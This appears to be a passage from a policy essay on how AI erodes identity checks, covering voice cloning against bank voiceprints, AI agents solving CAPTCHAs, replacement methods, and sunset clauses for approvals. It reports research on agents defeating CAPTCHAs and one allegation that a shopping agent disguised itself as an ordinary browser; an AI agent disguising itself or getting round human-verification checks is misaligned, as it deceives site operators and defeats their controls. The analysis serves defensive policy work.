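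Lloyds Banking Group kept using voice authentication. In November 2024, 21 months after Cox's test, the BBC reported that one of its journalists had used a clone of her voice to pass the checks at Santander and at Halifax, which is part of the Lloyds group. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers, and that this terrified him.

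Losses from AI impersonation are poor evidence of how often criminals defeat voiceprints, because many of these frauds target people. McConvey (2026) reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that criminals used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the bank Fideuram. Abolishing voice login would not reduce a bank's exposure to fraud in which an employee or customer believes a false message.

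### Required, permitted or left open

Hardly any rule requires a voiceprint. The nearest American example is an Immigration and Customs Enforcement programme that used voiceprints in 2023 to confirm migrants' identities at regular check-ins, as EPIC and the ACLU told NIST. The agency could presumably choose another method without new legislation. A person who wants someone else to take the call can also supply as many clean recordings as a cloning tool needs, a problem that banks mostly don't face. If a statute did require voice, firms would have to keep using it until lawmakers changed the law, however unreliable it became.

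Under current European payments law, a customer who pays electronically or logs in to a payment account online must usually pass strong customer authentication, which combines at least two elements from the categories of knowledge, possession and inherence (physical or behavioural traits). In a June 2019 opinion for national supervisors, the European Banking Authority listed voice recognition as an example of inherence, alongside fingerprints, face geometry and typing rhythm. A bank can therefore pair a voiceprint with a PIN or a registered phone, but can't rely on the voiceprint alone.

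Being on the list does not guarantee that a method complies. The EBA said compliance depends on how well a firm implements the method, and the technical standards behind the opinion require a "very low probability" that the system accepts an unauthorised person. A voice check that accepts most cloned voices may already fail that test, even if the list stays the same. But neither document gives a number for "very low". A bank that wants to keep using voiceprints can cite the opinion, while a supervisor who objects has to produce evidence about that bank's system.

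The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The April 2026 compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the two-element requirement and describes inherence broadly enough to cover voice. It also adds an exception that lets a firm use two elements from the inherence category if it demonstrates to its national authority that they are fully independent at all times and that security stays high. IDnow gives combined face and voice recognition as an example of what this could allow.

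It will be difficult to show that face and voice checks fail independently. One video of Marta on social media supplies material to clone both her face and her voice, and if the customer's phone captures both samples, one compromised phone can deliver both fakes. Suppose a cloned face passes 10 percent of the time and a cloned voice 20 percent. If the two checks failed independently, an impostor would pass both 2 percent of the time. If the cloned voice passed every time the cloned face did, the impostor would pass both 10 percent of the time, and the voice check would add no protection.

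The EBA must write guidelines on judging independence within 18 months of the regulation's entry into force. The new regime would apply 21 months after entry into force, so banks might have only three months between the guidelines and the start date. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* gives the same 21-month timetable for the companion directive. None of this is law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to hold its second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

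The regulation would let banks choose how to authenticate telephone payments. Orders that a customer places by phone are exempt from strong customer authentication, provided that the bank carries out security checks "allowing a form of authentication". The exemption neither names voice authentication nor excludes it, so a bank that uses it cannot point to regulatory approval if something goes wrong, but the exemption also gives nobody a reason to revisit the choice. Banks then keep using voice mostly because they have already invested in it and enrolled customers.

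The regulation would require the EBA to review its technical standards "on a regular basis" to take account of new technology, but sets no interval. Another provision may unintentionally favour voice authentication. Banks must offer customers more than one way to authenticate and generally can't require them to own a smartphone to do so. A voiceprint is a cheap way to meet that duty. A small device that generates codes also meets it and is immune to voice cloning, but the bank has to buy and post one to each customer who needs it.

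### Two American responses

In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state, sent firms a letter on authentication. Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department recommended avoiding authentication by text message, voice or video and choosing factors that can withstand deepfakes. The letter created no new requirements, but it reminded firms that from 1 November 2025 they would need multi-factor authentication for everyone who uses their systems, including customers, according to Alston & Bird (2024).

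A firm in New York can thus continue to use voiceprints without automatically breaking a rule. But the letter makes doing so riskier. Eroded methods normally stay in use because the legal risk falls on the bank that abandons a familiar method. After this letter, a bank that let someone empty an account with a cloned voice would have to explain why it had disregarded its supervisor's advice.

NIST went further in its final text of July 2025, which states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The text makes no exception for voice combined with another factor, and NIST did not place voice in the restricted category it uses for codes sent over the telephone network. NIST still accepts faces and fingerprints, with attack detection required for faces and recommended for fingerprints.

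Even without that sentence, most telephone voiceprints would fail NIST's other requirements. A biometric may only supplement a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key, and the user must always have a non-biometric option. NIST also recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device, because a central system is open to attack on a larger scale. A thief needs Marta's phone to exploit its fingerprint reader, but can attack her bank's voiceprint line from any telephone and try the same approach on the next customer a minute later.

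The ban was probably easy for federal agencies to accept. EPIC and the ACLU, which had urged NIST in April 2023 to steer agencies away from voiceprints, acknowledged that most federal identity proofing did not use them. Agencies therefore had little investment to write off and few enrolled users to move, unlike with knowledge quizzes, which they kept for years after NIST turned against them. A banking regulator that copied the ban would meet much more resistance.

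NIST's guidelines don't bind private banks, but they can influence them through certification. The Kantara Initiative certifies identity services against the guidelines, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara has published criteria for the new authentication volume. A company that wants its login service certified under these criteria presumably can't use voice to authenticate users.

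### "One signal among several"

Banks usually answer that voice is only one of several signals, as Lloyds did in 2023. The argument is reasonable in principle, but whether it works depends on how much weight the bank gives to a voice match and on what the other signals are.

At a threshold of 70 in the invented example, 97.7 percent of genuine customers match, compared with 84 percent of clones and about 0.009 percent of strangers using their own voices. A genuine customer is therefore about 11,000 times as likely to match as such a stranger, but only about 1.16 times as likely as a clone. Suppose that one caller in 1,000 is an impostor. After a match, the chance that the caller is an impostor drops to about one in 11 million if impostors use their own voices, but only to about one in 1,160 if they use clones.

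A bank that tuned its fraud scores before cloning became cheap would overrate a voice match by a factor of nearly 10,000 against these attackers. Even though its system combines several signals, the voice match could outweigh a warning from the others. The bank has to re-estimate the weight it gives a match by regularly attacking its own system with current clones of customers' or employees' voices, made with their consent.

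The other signals also need to be hard for the same attacker to produce. Cox's bank asked for a date of birth as well as the voice, but a criminal with a voice clone can often buy the date of birth. The customer's behaviour is a better signal, though it may not remain one for long. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate it, down to an ordinary typing speed. A cryptographic key on the customer's registered phone is much more useful, because a recording of the customer's voice doesn't help an attacker obtain it.

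Payment monitoring also provides some independent protection. The new EU regulation would require the payer's bank to check each transaction for signs of fraud before executing it, and to refund the customer if it can't show that it did so. That liability gives the bank a stronger reason to care whether its voice check works. But monitoring protects only payments, so it would not have stopped an impostor from hearing Cox's balance and recent transactions, which a criminal could use to impersonate the bank in a later call.

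The reply holds best when a match gives the caller no added access. If Marta's bank requires her registered phone for any change to the account, and uses the voiceprint only to send mismatched calls for further checks, a good clone only avoids those checks. The voiceprint still catches impostors who don't use a clone. But if a match lets the caller skip the passcode, the voiceprint has replaced another signal, and the bank is less secure than it would be without the voiceprint.

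## CAPTCHAs and other tests that a user is human

A program facing a CAPTCHA has an easier task than a cloned voice, because it only has to pass as a human rather than as one particular customer. Websites use these puzzles to stop abuse that is worthwhile only in bulk, such as spam or mass registration. In November 1999, for example, the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll asking which graduate school in computer science was best, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own. Each school finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000.

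### A test with a built-in expiry

*CAPTCHA*, the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that set out the theory of these tests, used the poll as an example. It defined a CAPTCHA as a test that most people can pass, and for which any program that passes often must also solve a hard AI problem. A problem counted as hard if no existing program solved it and AI researchers agreed that writing one would be difficult. The test's code had to be public, so only the random choices behind each puzzle could be kept secret.

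Von Ahn and colleagues took this approach from cryptography, where a cipher may rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If factoring gets faster, cryptographers can switch to longer numbers, but a CAPTCHA has no comparable setting to make it harder. Von Ahn and colleagues also acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. So even when CAPTCHAs were introduced, they could be expected to fail at some point, though nobody knew when.

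The researchers who introduced CAPTCHAs called them a win-win, since either the test would keep working or somebody would have solved a useful problem. But a solution that helped AI research also weakened the protection of any website that kept using the puzzle. They proposed switching to a new puzzle, which works only if operators notice the failure and researchers can still find a task that people can do in seconds and software can't.

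### From warped letters to reputation

The first widely used CAPTCHAs required visitors to type distorted letters. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2014 automated tools could read these letters with over 99 percent accuracy. Website operators switched to image grids, where visitors select the squares containing, say, a bus. In 2016, a deep-learning attack solved about 71 percent of the grids in Google's reCAPTCHA, the most common service.

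Google came to rely more on information about the visitor than on puzzles. Version 2 of reCAPTCHA shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot" and examines the browser, its cookies and its history. A visitor with a good reputation passes with one click, while a suspicious one gets an image grid. Version 3 usually shows the visitor nothing. It gives the website a score between 0 and 1, and the website decides what score is high enough.

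Scoring of this kind abandons the original idea of setting a task that machines can't do. It also works partly because Google keeps the details secret, which the 2003 definition ruled out. A high score indicates that a browser's history resembles an ordinary customer's. People who clear their cookies or have no Google account may look suspicious, and many sites then show them the image grid. Bots with no history get the same grid, so its remaining ability to stop bots matters most for visitors with the lowest scores.

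### How people and machines compare

Searles and colleagues recruited 1,400 people online, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs between them, and compared the results with the best published attacks.

| Type | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Bots: accuracy | Bots: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 71–85% | 3–5 | 100% | 1.4 |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
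| hCaptcha image grid | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |

The comparison somewhat favors the bots. Their figures come from other researchers' papers, which were written at different times and tested bots under different conditions. For distorted text, the human figure measures how often participants agreed with each other, and it rises considerably if capitalization is ignored. Still, a puzzle that people fail one time in five can't be much use for telling them apart from software that does about as well.

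Von Ahn and colleagues' method for widening a narrow gap was to set several puzzles in a row. The next table shows what happens if a visitor must solve at least four out of five, assuming that the attempts are independent. The first two rows use results from *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested people and AI agents on newer, interactive puzzles. The last two use the reCAPTCHA grid figures from 2023.

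| Solver | One puzzle | At least four of five |
|---|---|---|
| People, interactive puzzles | 93% | 96% |
| Best AI agent, May 2025 | 40% | 9% |
| People, reCAPTCHA grid | 81% | 76% |
| Bot, reCAPTCHA grid | 85% | 84% |

Repetition works while people are clearly better than machines. Once machines are ahead, it turns away more people than bots.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported solving 100 percent of reCAPTCHA's image tests on Google's demonstration page. Their image classifier was right only about 82 percent of the time, but the service lets a visitor keep trying. They found no significant difference between the number of puzzles that people and the bot had to solve. Google's records of the visitor were evidently a better defence than the image tests. When every run came from the same network address, the service began to serve puzzle after puzzle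 after about 20 runs, and the researchers gave up at around 200.

That attack needed some 14,000 labelled pictures, but the one in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's *Robot Visions* (2026) needed none. They ran two free, general-purpose image models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6 percent of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions, including some on real login pages. In offline tests, the models solved only 58 percent of one kind of grid and 43.5 percent of the other exactly right. They could still pass live sessions because the service allows retries and tolerates small mistakes, as it must if people are to get through. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds. All the browsers were fresh and not signed in to any account, so reputation did not help the bot.

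Results on newer puzzles look better for the defenders, but they go out of date quickly. Luo and colleagues tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types, which required dragging, counting or clicking in order. The best agent in May 2025, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40 percent. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reached 46.8 percent on the same puzzles in October 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the original test, so the gain came from better software around the model. Newer models did much better on some types. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that by February 2026 leading models solved the collection's animal-selection puzzles every time and its "Bingo" puzzles 80 to 90 percent of the time. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) separately compared performance on 26 types in commercial use. Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive general model, had the highest average,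 ahead of an agent designed specifically for those puzzles.

Liu and colleagues responded with 27 new puzzle types, such as judging which way a shadow falls or following an object hidden in moving dots. People solved 98.8 percent of the puzzles, while the best agent solved 5.9 percent. But the researchers had kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30 percent of a trial set, so the selection partly explains the low scores of similar models. The result is good evidence that such puzzles existed in early 2026, but little evidence of how long they will last. Their generator can produce endless new examples, which stops attackers from memorising answers but doesn't help once a model learns the skill a puzzle tests.

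Another defence is to check how the visitor solves the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90 percent. When eight of those types also required plausible clicks and drags, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 percent to 24 percent on them, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45 percent. These were general assistants, not built to imitate human mouse movements. Software that Sivakorn and Gottlieb built for that purpose passed more than 90 percent of sessions on a bot-detection service.

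### What a solved puzzle costs

Attackers have never needed AI to get past CAPTCHAs, because solving services pass each puzzle to a low-paid worker and return the answer within seconds. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found prices of around $1 per thousand puzzles. In the 2020s, services have advertised solving image grids for roughly $1 to $3 per thousand.

That price is the most a CAPTCHA ever added to an attacker's costs. It deters a spammer who earns 20 cents per thousand comments, but not someone reselling concert tickets. Blitz Quotidiano's *26 “bagarini digitali” rastrellano 15mila biglietti* describes 26 serial resellers in Italy who allegedly used fraudulent methods to buy 15,000 tickets for 278 concerts in 2022 and 2023. Their profit was over €2.5 million, or about €167 a ticket. If each ticket had required one image puzzle, human solvers would have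 charged about $45 to solve all 15,000.

For some time AI was more expensive than a solving service. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 agent that cost 2.4 cents per attempt and succeeded 60.7 percent of the time, or about $40 per thousand solved. In their own tests, a commercial AI assistant following written instructions cost 15 to 27 cents per puzzle and was often too slow for a live session. Their free models cost almost nothing to run, but one laptop would get through only about 830 sessions a day, counting the time lost on failures. A solving service would charge less than $3 for the same number.

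AI has therefore lowered the cost of passing these tests by less than the success rates suggest. The larger change is that an attacker no longer has to find and pay a service to solve them, and an AI agent that meets a CAPTCHA during a task can solve it and continue.

### Where the law mentions CAPTCHAs

Lawmakers have worried most about bots in ticketing. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) makes it unlawful to circumvent a "security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It covers public events at venues holding more than 200 people. Sellers don't have to use a CAPTCHA or any other control, but the Act protects whichever one they choose, so they can replace a failed CAPTCHA without a change in the law.

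Bypassing a puzzle that serves one of the Act's purposes remains unlawful even if any laptop can solve it. But enforcement requires someone to identify the buyer afterwards, and the Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the Act only in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. A 2019 reform of EU consumer law similarly prohibits traders from reselling tickets that they acquired by using automated means to get around a purchase limit.

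Italy regulates ticket sales in more technical detail. In a case about the ticket seller TicketOne, the competition authority, AGCM, described how popular concerts sold out as soon as sales opened, while tickets appeared on other sites at much higher prices. In a paper for a hearing, SIAE (2017), the Italian authors' and publishers' society, listed a ban on bots and the use of CAPTCHAs as two separate measures, alongside named tickets and controlled dynamic pricing. Ministers issued technical rules on ticket resale in March 2018, and the communications authority, AGCOM, still cites them in its decisions.

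It is less clear how far those rules require a seller's system to distinguish buyers from bots. The enforcement powers AGCOM relies on mostly concern what happens after the sale. In a 2026 order about the resale platform TicketSwap, AGCOM cites powers to have offers removed and, in serious cases, websites blocked. Italian law also provides for named tickets, and holders can have the name changed for no more than the handling cost. Checking names at the door makes bulk buying less profitable, even if bots get through the online queue.

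Disability law makes an explicit exception for CAPTCHAs. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard for making websites usable by disabled people, require a text description for every meaningful image. Because describing a CAPTCHA would give a bot the answer, the guidelines let a site describe only the puzzle's purpose, as long as it also offers a version for another sense, usually hearing. US rules for federal agencies' technology refer to WCAG 2.0, from 2008, and a 2024 rule for state and local governments refers to version 2.1, from 2018. These references are to fixed versions, so they don't change when WCAG is updated.

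The exception permits CAPTCHAs but doesn't require them, though it is based on the assumption that they work. The audio version also gives attackers a second way to get past the test. Plesner and colleagues cite an early study with a success rate of up to 71 percent on audio puzzles, and speech recognition has improved greatly since then. People who can neither see nor hear well may be unable to pass either version.

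WCAG 2.2, published in 2023, added a rule that sites may not make users transcribe distorted text to log in unless they offer another way in or some help with the task. At the level that laws normally adopt, sites may still ask users to recognise objects, so image grids remain allowed even though AI has eroded them too. Laws that still cite version 2.0 or 2.1 don't include even this restriction.

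Legal mandates for CAPTCHAs are therefore few, and most of the lock-in comes from procurement, guidance and habit. In a 2023 study, Searles and colleagues found reCAPTCHA on 68 of 200 popular websites. They also cite a much larger survey in which it accounted for 97 percent of the 15.2 million sites using any CAPTCHA. It is easy to install and free for small sites, and a familiar name makes it easier to answer questions about bot protection on a security questionnaire. The burden falls mainly on visitors. In one part of the study, 30 percent of the people who started a paid task abandoned it, and older participants took longer on nearly every type of CAPTCHA. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA version 2, concluded that the technology should be deprecated, and websites can stop using it without a regulator's approval.

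### What could replace the puzzle

The main proposals replace the visitor's answer with some other evidence, and none of them establishes quite what a CAPTCHA was supposed to.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | A genuine, unmodified device made the request | Whether a person is using the device |
| Proof of work | Somebody spent computing time | Whether a person is involved at all |
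| Personhood credential | An issuer once accepted the holder as a distinct person | Whether that person is present or has lent the credential |

In device attestation, a secure chip in a phone or computer certifies that the device is genuine. Apple introduced a version called Private Access Tokens in 2022. The website asks for a token, Apple confirms to a separate issuer that the device is genuine, and the issuer signs a token without learning which website the visitor wants. The website can check the signature but can't identify the device. This is quick, private and accessible, and image recognition doesn't help forge a signature. But a criminal can buy many genuine phones, so the issuer has to limit how many tokens each one gets.

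The stronger objection is that attestation lets a few manufacturers decide which devices count as trustworthy. Someone with an old phone or a self-built operating system may not qualify. In 2023, Google proposed a similar system for web browsers, Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it within months after critics argued that it would threaten the open web.

Proof of work makes the visitor's browser do a calculation. The website sends a random string, and the browser looks for a number that, combined with the string, produces a hash (a fixed-length digital fingerprint) beginning with *k* zero bits. Each try succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so the browser needs about 2<sup>*k*</sup> tries on average, while the website can check the answer by computing a single hash. Proof of work requires no account and collects no personal data.

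The weakness of proof of work is that computing is cheap. If a cloud processor core costs four cents an hour, one second of work costs about a thousandth of a cent. To cost an attacker as much as even the cheapest human solving service, a site would have to require about 90 seconds of work per visit, and a cheap phone would take longer than the attacker's server. Proof of work can still slow down software that copies millions of pages, since the cost applies to each page, but it is nearly useless where one successful visit is valuable.

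Personhood credentials come closest to the original purpose of CAPTCHAs. In the 2024 proposal by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, an issuer such as a government checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from that issuer. The holder can then prove to any website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so it can limit each holder to one account or four tickets, but two websites can't match their records to the same person.

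The hard part is preventing anyone from enrolling twice. A face login compares the user with one stored record, whereas a duplicate check compares each applicant with everyone already enrolled. At the false match rate of one in 10,000 that NIST allows for face checks, a newcomer to a register of a million people would wrongly match about 100 of them. An issuer therefore needs either a far more precise biometric or reliable state records. World, a company formerly named Worldcoin, scans irises for this reason. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in the country.

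Relying on state records avoids a new biometric database, but it excludes people without papers and lets governments cut someone off from much of the web. An issuer that enrols people remotely also has every weakness of remote identity proofing, and someone with a face generator that defeats the enrolment check could enrol any number of fake people. Competing issuers would reduce the danger of central control, although each extra issuer might give everyone one more credential. Holders can also sell or lend their credentials, much as CAPTCHA-solving services sell solutions, but the limit of one credential per person from each issuer should at least raise the price.

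### When the visitor is somebody's agent

Luo et al. and Song et al. both treat CAPTCHAs mainly as an obstacle for AI agents that carry out tasks on the web, so from their point of view solving one is a useful skill. An attacker can use the same skill, and the website receives much the same input in both cases.

Suppose Marta asks an AI assistant to buy two concert tickets on a site that allows four per customer. The assistant solves the CAPTCHA and pays with her card. Ines uses a program to buy 400 tickets through 100 false accounts, and it sends all the CAPTCHAs to a service where people solve them. A test that perfectly distinguished humans from bots would stop Marta's assistant but let Ines's program through, because people solved its CAPTCHAs.

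The ticket seller needs to know whether a buyer is acting for an identifiable customer who has authorised the purchase and is within the purchase limit. The EU rule on resale already focuses on the limit. It is less clear how the BOTS Act applies to Marta. Her assistant broke no purchase limit but got past a technological control, and whether that counts as circumvention may depend on whether the seller used the puzzle to enforce the limit or simply to keep software out. The seller's terms may also forbid automated purchases. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had disguised itself as an ordinary browser while acting for customers.

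Agents could identify themselves instead. Under a draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the website looks up who operates it. This proves which company runs the agent but not which customer sent it, so a seller enforcing a limit per person would also need proof that Marta authorized the agent, perhaps from a personhood credential or an electronic ID. Signing is useful only if websites let in agents that identify themselves. If a site blocks them all, developers have a reason to keep making their agents better at solving CAPTCHAs.

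Some acts, such as voting, signing a consent form or making a sworn statement, should still require the person, because they lose their purpose if an agent completes them unsupervised, even with permission. A law could require the person to confirm each such act themselves, for example with a key on their phone that the agent can't use. For most purchases and enquiries, it would be more useful to require proof of who is responsible for the visitor than proof that the visitor is human.

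## Sunset clauses and fixed end dates

A sunset clause ends a rule or an approval on a set date or event unless somebody renews it. If a regulator does nothing, an eroded method therefore goes out of use, whereas an open-ended approval would leave it in place. "CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" recognized in 2003 that software might eventually solve every puzzle, but the people who later wrote CAPTCHAs into accessibility rules did not have to say when the puzzles would no longer qualify.

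BaFin's 2017 circular on video identification set a deadline for an evaluation but had no sunset clause, so banks could keep using the method while the evaluation was overdue. If the approval had expired at the deadline in June 2020, BaFin would have had to finish the evaluation on time or justify an extension. But that was the first summer of the Covid pandemic, when banks could least easily send customers to a branch, so BaFin would almost certainly have extended the approval even without evidence from the evaluation.

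### Choices in drafting a sunset

Suppose a regulator writes, "Approval of video identification ends on 31 December 2028. The authority may renew it once, for up to two years, if it has published independent tests against current attacks by 30 June 2028." This clause specifies what ends, when it ends, who must act to prevent that, and what evidence they must publish first. The drafter could have decided each of these points differently.

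| What ends | Example | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule | The repeal clause in Germany's draft video ordinance | Firms fall back on the general law, which may be stricter or looser |
| The approval of one method | Germany's provisional recognition of new identification methods | Firms must use another approved method |
| One firm's certificate | The yearly self-certification of online notary providers in Florida | The method stays approved, and the firm applies again |

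Ending the whole rule is the riskiest choice, because a rule like BaFin's circular both permits video calls and imposes safeguards on them. If it lapsed, one bank might conclude that video calls were no longer allowed, and another that it could use them without the finger check. The German insurers who objected to the draft ordinance's repeal clause read the new EU law as permitting video calls. Ending only a firm's certificate does too little, because nobody has to ask whether the listed method still works. When a method is eroding, it makes most sense to end its approval but keep the safeguards in force for as long as anyone uses it.

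A drafter can also tie the end to an event, such as the arrival of a better method. This avoids guessing a date, but the event has to be defined. The German government's bill on the European digital identity wallet, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der unionsrechtlichen Vorschriften über die Europäische Brieftasche* (Bundestag, 2026), treats a wallet as provided on the day the responsible ministry announces it on its website. If an approval of video identification ended "when a wallet has been provided", it would end on that day, even if hardly anyone had installed the wallet. An event such as "when 70 percent of new customers can use an electronic ID" would be more useful, but someone would have to measure that share.

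The evidence for a renewal needs to be available before the decision, but the experiment clause in the German bill reverses this order. It would let the ministry test exceptions to the wallet rules, including new ways of identifying people when they first set up a wallet. Each trial could last at most two years, and the ministry could repeat it if circumstances justified it. The scientific evaluation, however, is supposed to take place within two years after the trial's time limit expires. A ministry that started a trial in January 2027 would have to decide whether to repeat it by January 2029, but might not receive the evaluation until January 2031.

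A separate draft before a Bundestag committee, for a more general experiment clause, caps approvals at four years and allows one extension on application. Limiting extensions guarantees that a trial ends or becomes ordinary law, though people may have learned little from it by then.

### What happens when the date comes

Legal scholars have argued about temporary laws for decades, mostly in areas such as tax and surveillance. Jacob Gersen argues for them in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) because they let legislators act at once on a new risk they know little about, then decide again when they know more. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which applies a rule for a limited time, often on a small scale, in order to evaluate it. Approving a new identity check for two years is closer to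 an experiment, while ending the approval of an old one is a sunset in the usual sense.

Rebecca Kysar is much more sceptical in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring provisions in US tax law. She argues that each expiry date gives interest groups another chance to lobby and lawmakers another chance to collect their support. The US tax credit for research began as a temporary measure in 1981, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Similarly, 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

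Some of these provisions may have worked well, so their routine renewal doesn't prove that they should have ended. A law can also expire without having failed. The US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not pass an extension, which is better evidence of the votes in Congress than of the ban's effects.

A regulator can renew an approval much more easily than a legislature can renew a statute, so renewal is likely to be even more routine for identity checks. The firms that use a method will also be better represented than the people it fails to protect, because a bank can say how many customers it would lose without video calls, while next year's victims of identity theft don't yet know who they are. The evidence required for renewal therefore probably matters more than the end date. If the regulator has to publish the results of an attack test by someone with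 no stake in the method, it can still renew approval of a weak method, but the results will be public when it does.

### How long should an approval last?

The falling price of AI offers a rough way to think about how long an approval should last. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI and estimates that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. If an attack costing €10,000 became cheaper at the same rate, it would cost about €770 after one year, €59 after two and under €5 after three.

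The rate at which AI prices fall is uncertain. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices for AI services and found that quality-adjusted prices fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer reasoning models use more text for each task.

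| Assumed fall in price | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | €10,000 | €770 | €59 | €4.60 |
| 4.7-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, older performance levels) | €10,000 | €2,130 | €450 | €96 |
| 0.73 log points a year (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | €10,000 | €4,820 | €2,320 | €1,120 |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

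Roodman and Bye's measure is closer to the situation of an attacker facing a method that never changes, who needs a forgery of fixed quality and can buy it from whichever model is now cheapest. If the provider improves its check every year, the attacker has to pay for newer models, and the price may fall much more slowly. In either case, a benchmark score in mathematics or chess is only an indirect measure of the quality of a forged face.

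Many attacks also include costs that have nothing to do with computing. The attacker may need stolen identity documents, access to the victim's post or phone, and money mules, people who let criminals move funds through their accounts. Write *F* for these costs, *S* for the part of the cost that gets cheaper with AI, and *r* for the yearly rate at which it does. After *t* years the attack costs

*A*(*t*) = *F* + *S* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

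Suppose a false account is worth €500 to a criminal and the attack now costs €10,000. If the whole cost is computing, the attack becomes profitable after 14 months at the 13-fold rate and after 23 months at the 4.7-fold rate. If €300 of the cost is for documents and mules, those times rise to 18 and 30 months. If documents and mules cost more than €500, the attack is never profitable, however cheap the software becomes. CAPTCHA-solving services are a real example of such a minimum cost, because their prices depend on wages.

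The calculation also assumes that the criminal pays for each attack separately. Someone who builds a tool for €10,000 and uses it to open 47 accounts, as many as the Dutch fraudster opened at ABN AMRO, has spent €213 per account on the first day. So a regulator can't work out the right expiry date from a price trend. But for a check that depends on images or sound, the trend is a good reason to choose a period of one or two years rather than the nine years that BaFin's 2017 requirements have already lasted.

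### Germany's provisional recognitions

Section 11(3) of Germany's Trust Services Act allows the federal network agency to provisionally recognise an innovative identification method for up to two years. An assessment body must first confirm that the method is as secure as an in-person check, and BSI has to agree. The agency and BSI then monitor the method for the whole period. They can require fixes, and the agency can prohibit the method if fixes aren't enough. In principle, the required monitoring makes this a better design than an end date alone.

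The agency used this power in April 2021 for fully automated video identification. Nahrgang (2021), in the company statement *Nect welcomes establishment of official criteria by BNetzA and BSI*, says the criteria focused on the AI's robustness and on preventing replayed recordings. Nect held two patents on preventing such replays. It had also carried out more than two million identifications in 2020, before there were official criteria for automated checks, so the method was already in mass use when it gained provisional legal status.

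Within weeks, the trade associations Bitkom and VATM objected to the criteria in *Anhörung zur Neugestaltung der Verfügung gemäß § 111* (2021), saying the agency had copied steps such as holding a finger over the card from video calls with human employees. They argued that covering part of the card only made sense for a human viewer and could make software less accurate. The objection was reasonable and shows a risk of approving a new method by analogy with an old one, especially as researchers had already defeated the finger check.

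According to IDnow (2021), the agency listed the company's automated product, AutoIdent, as an officially confirmed method in October 2021. Within three months, in a question in its consultation on registering prepaid SIM cards, the agency stated that deepfakes and other falsified video made it possible to manipulate video identification with relatively simple means. The associations Bitkom and VATM replied that they knew of no cases outside laboratories and called the danger extremely low. The agency's own statement was a good reason to test video checks before renewing any approval.

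The two years from the order ended in April 2023, but Nect was still offering automated identification in 2026. This doesn't show that the agency renewed its recognition, because insurers, lotteries and other customers use such products for purposes that the Trust Services Act doesn't cover. Because of these customers, a firm could lose its approval for electronic signatures and still have a business, which makes an expiry date easier to enforce.

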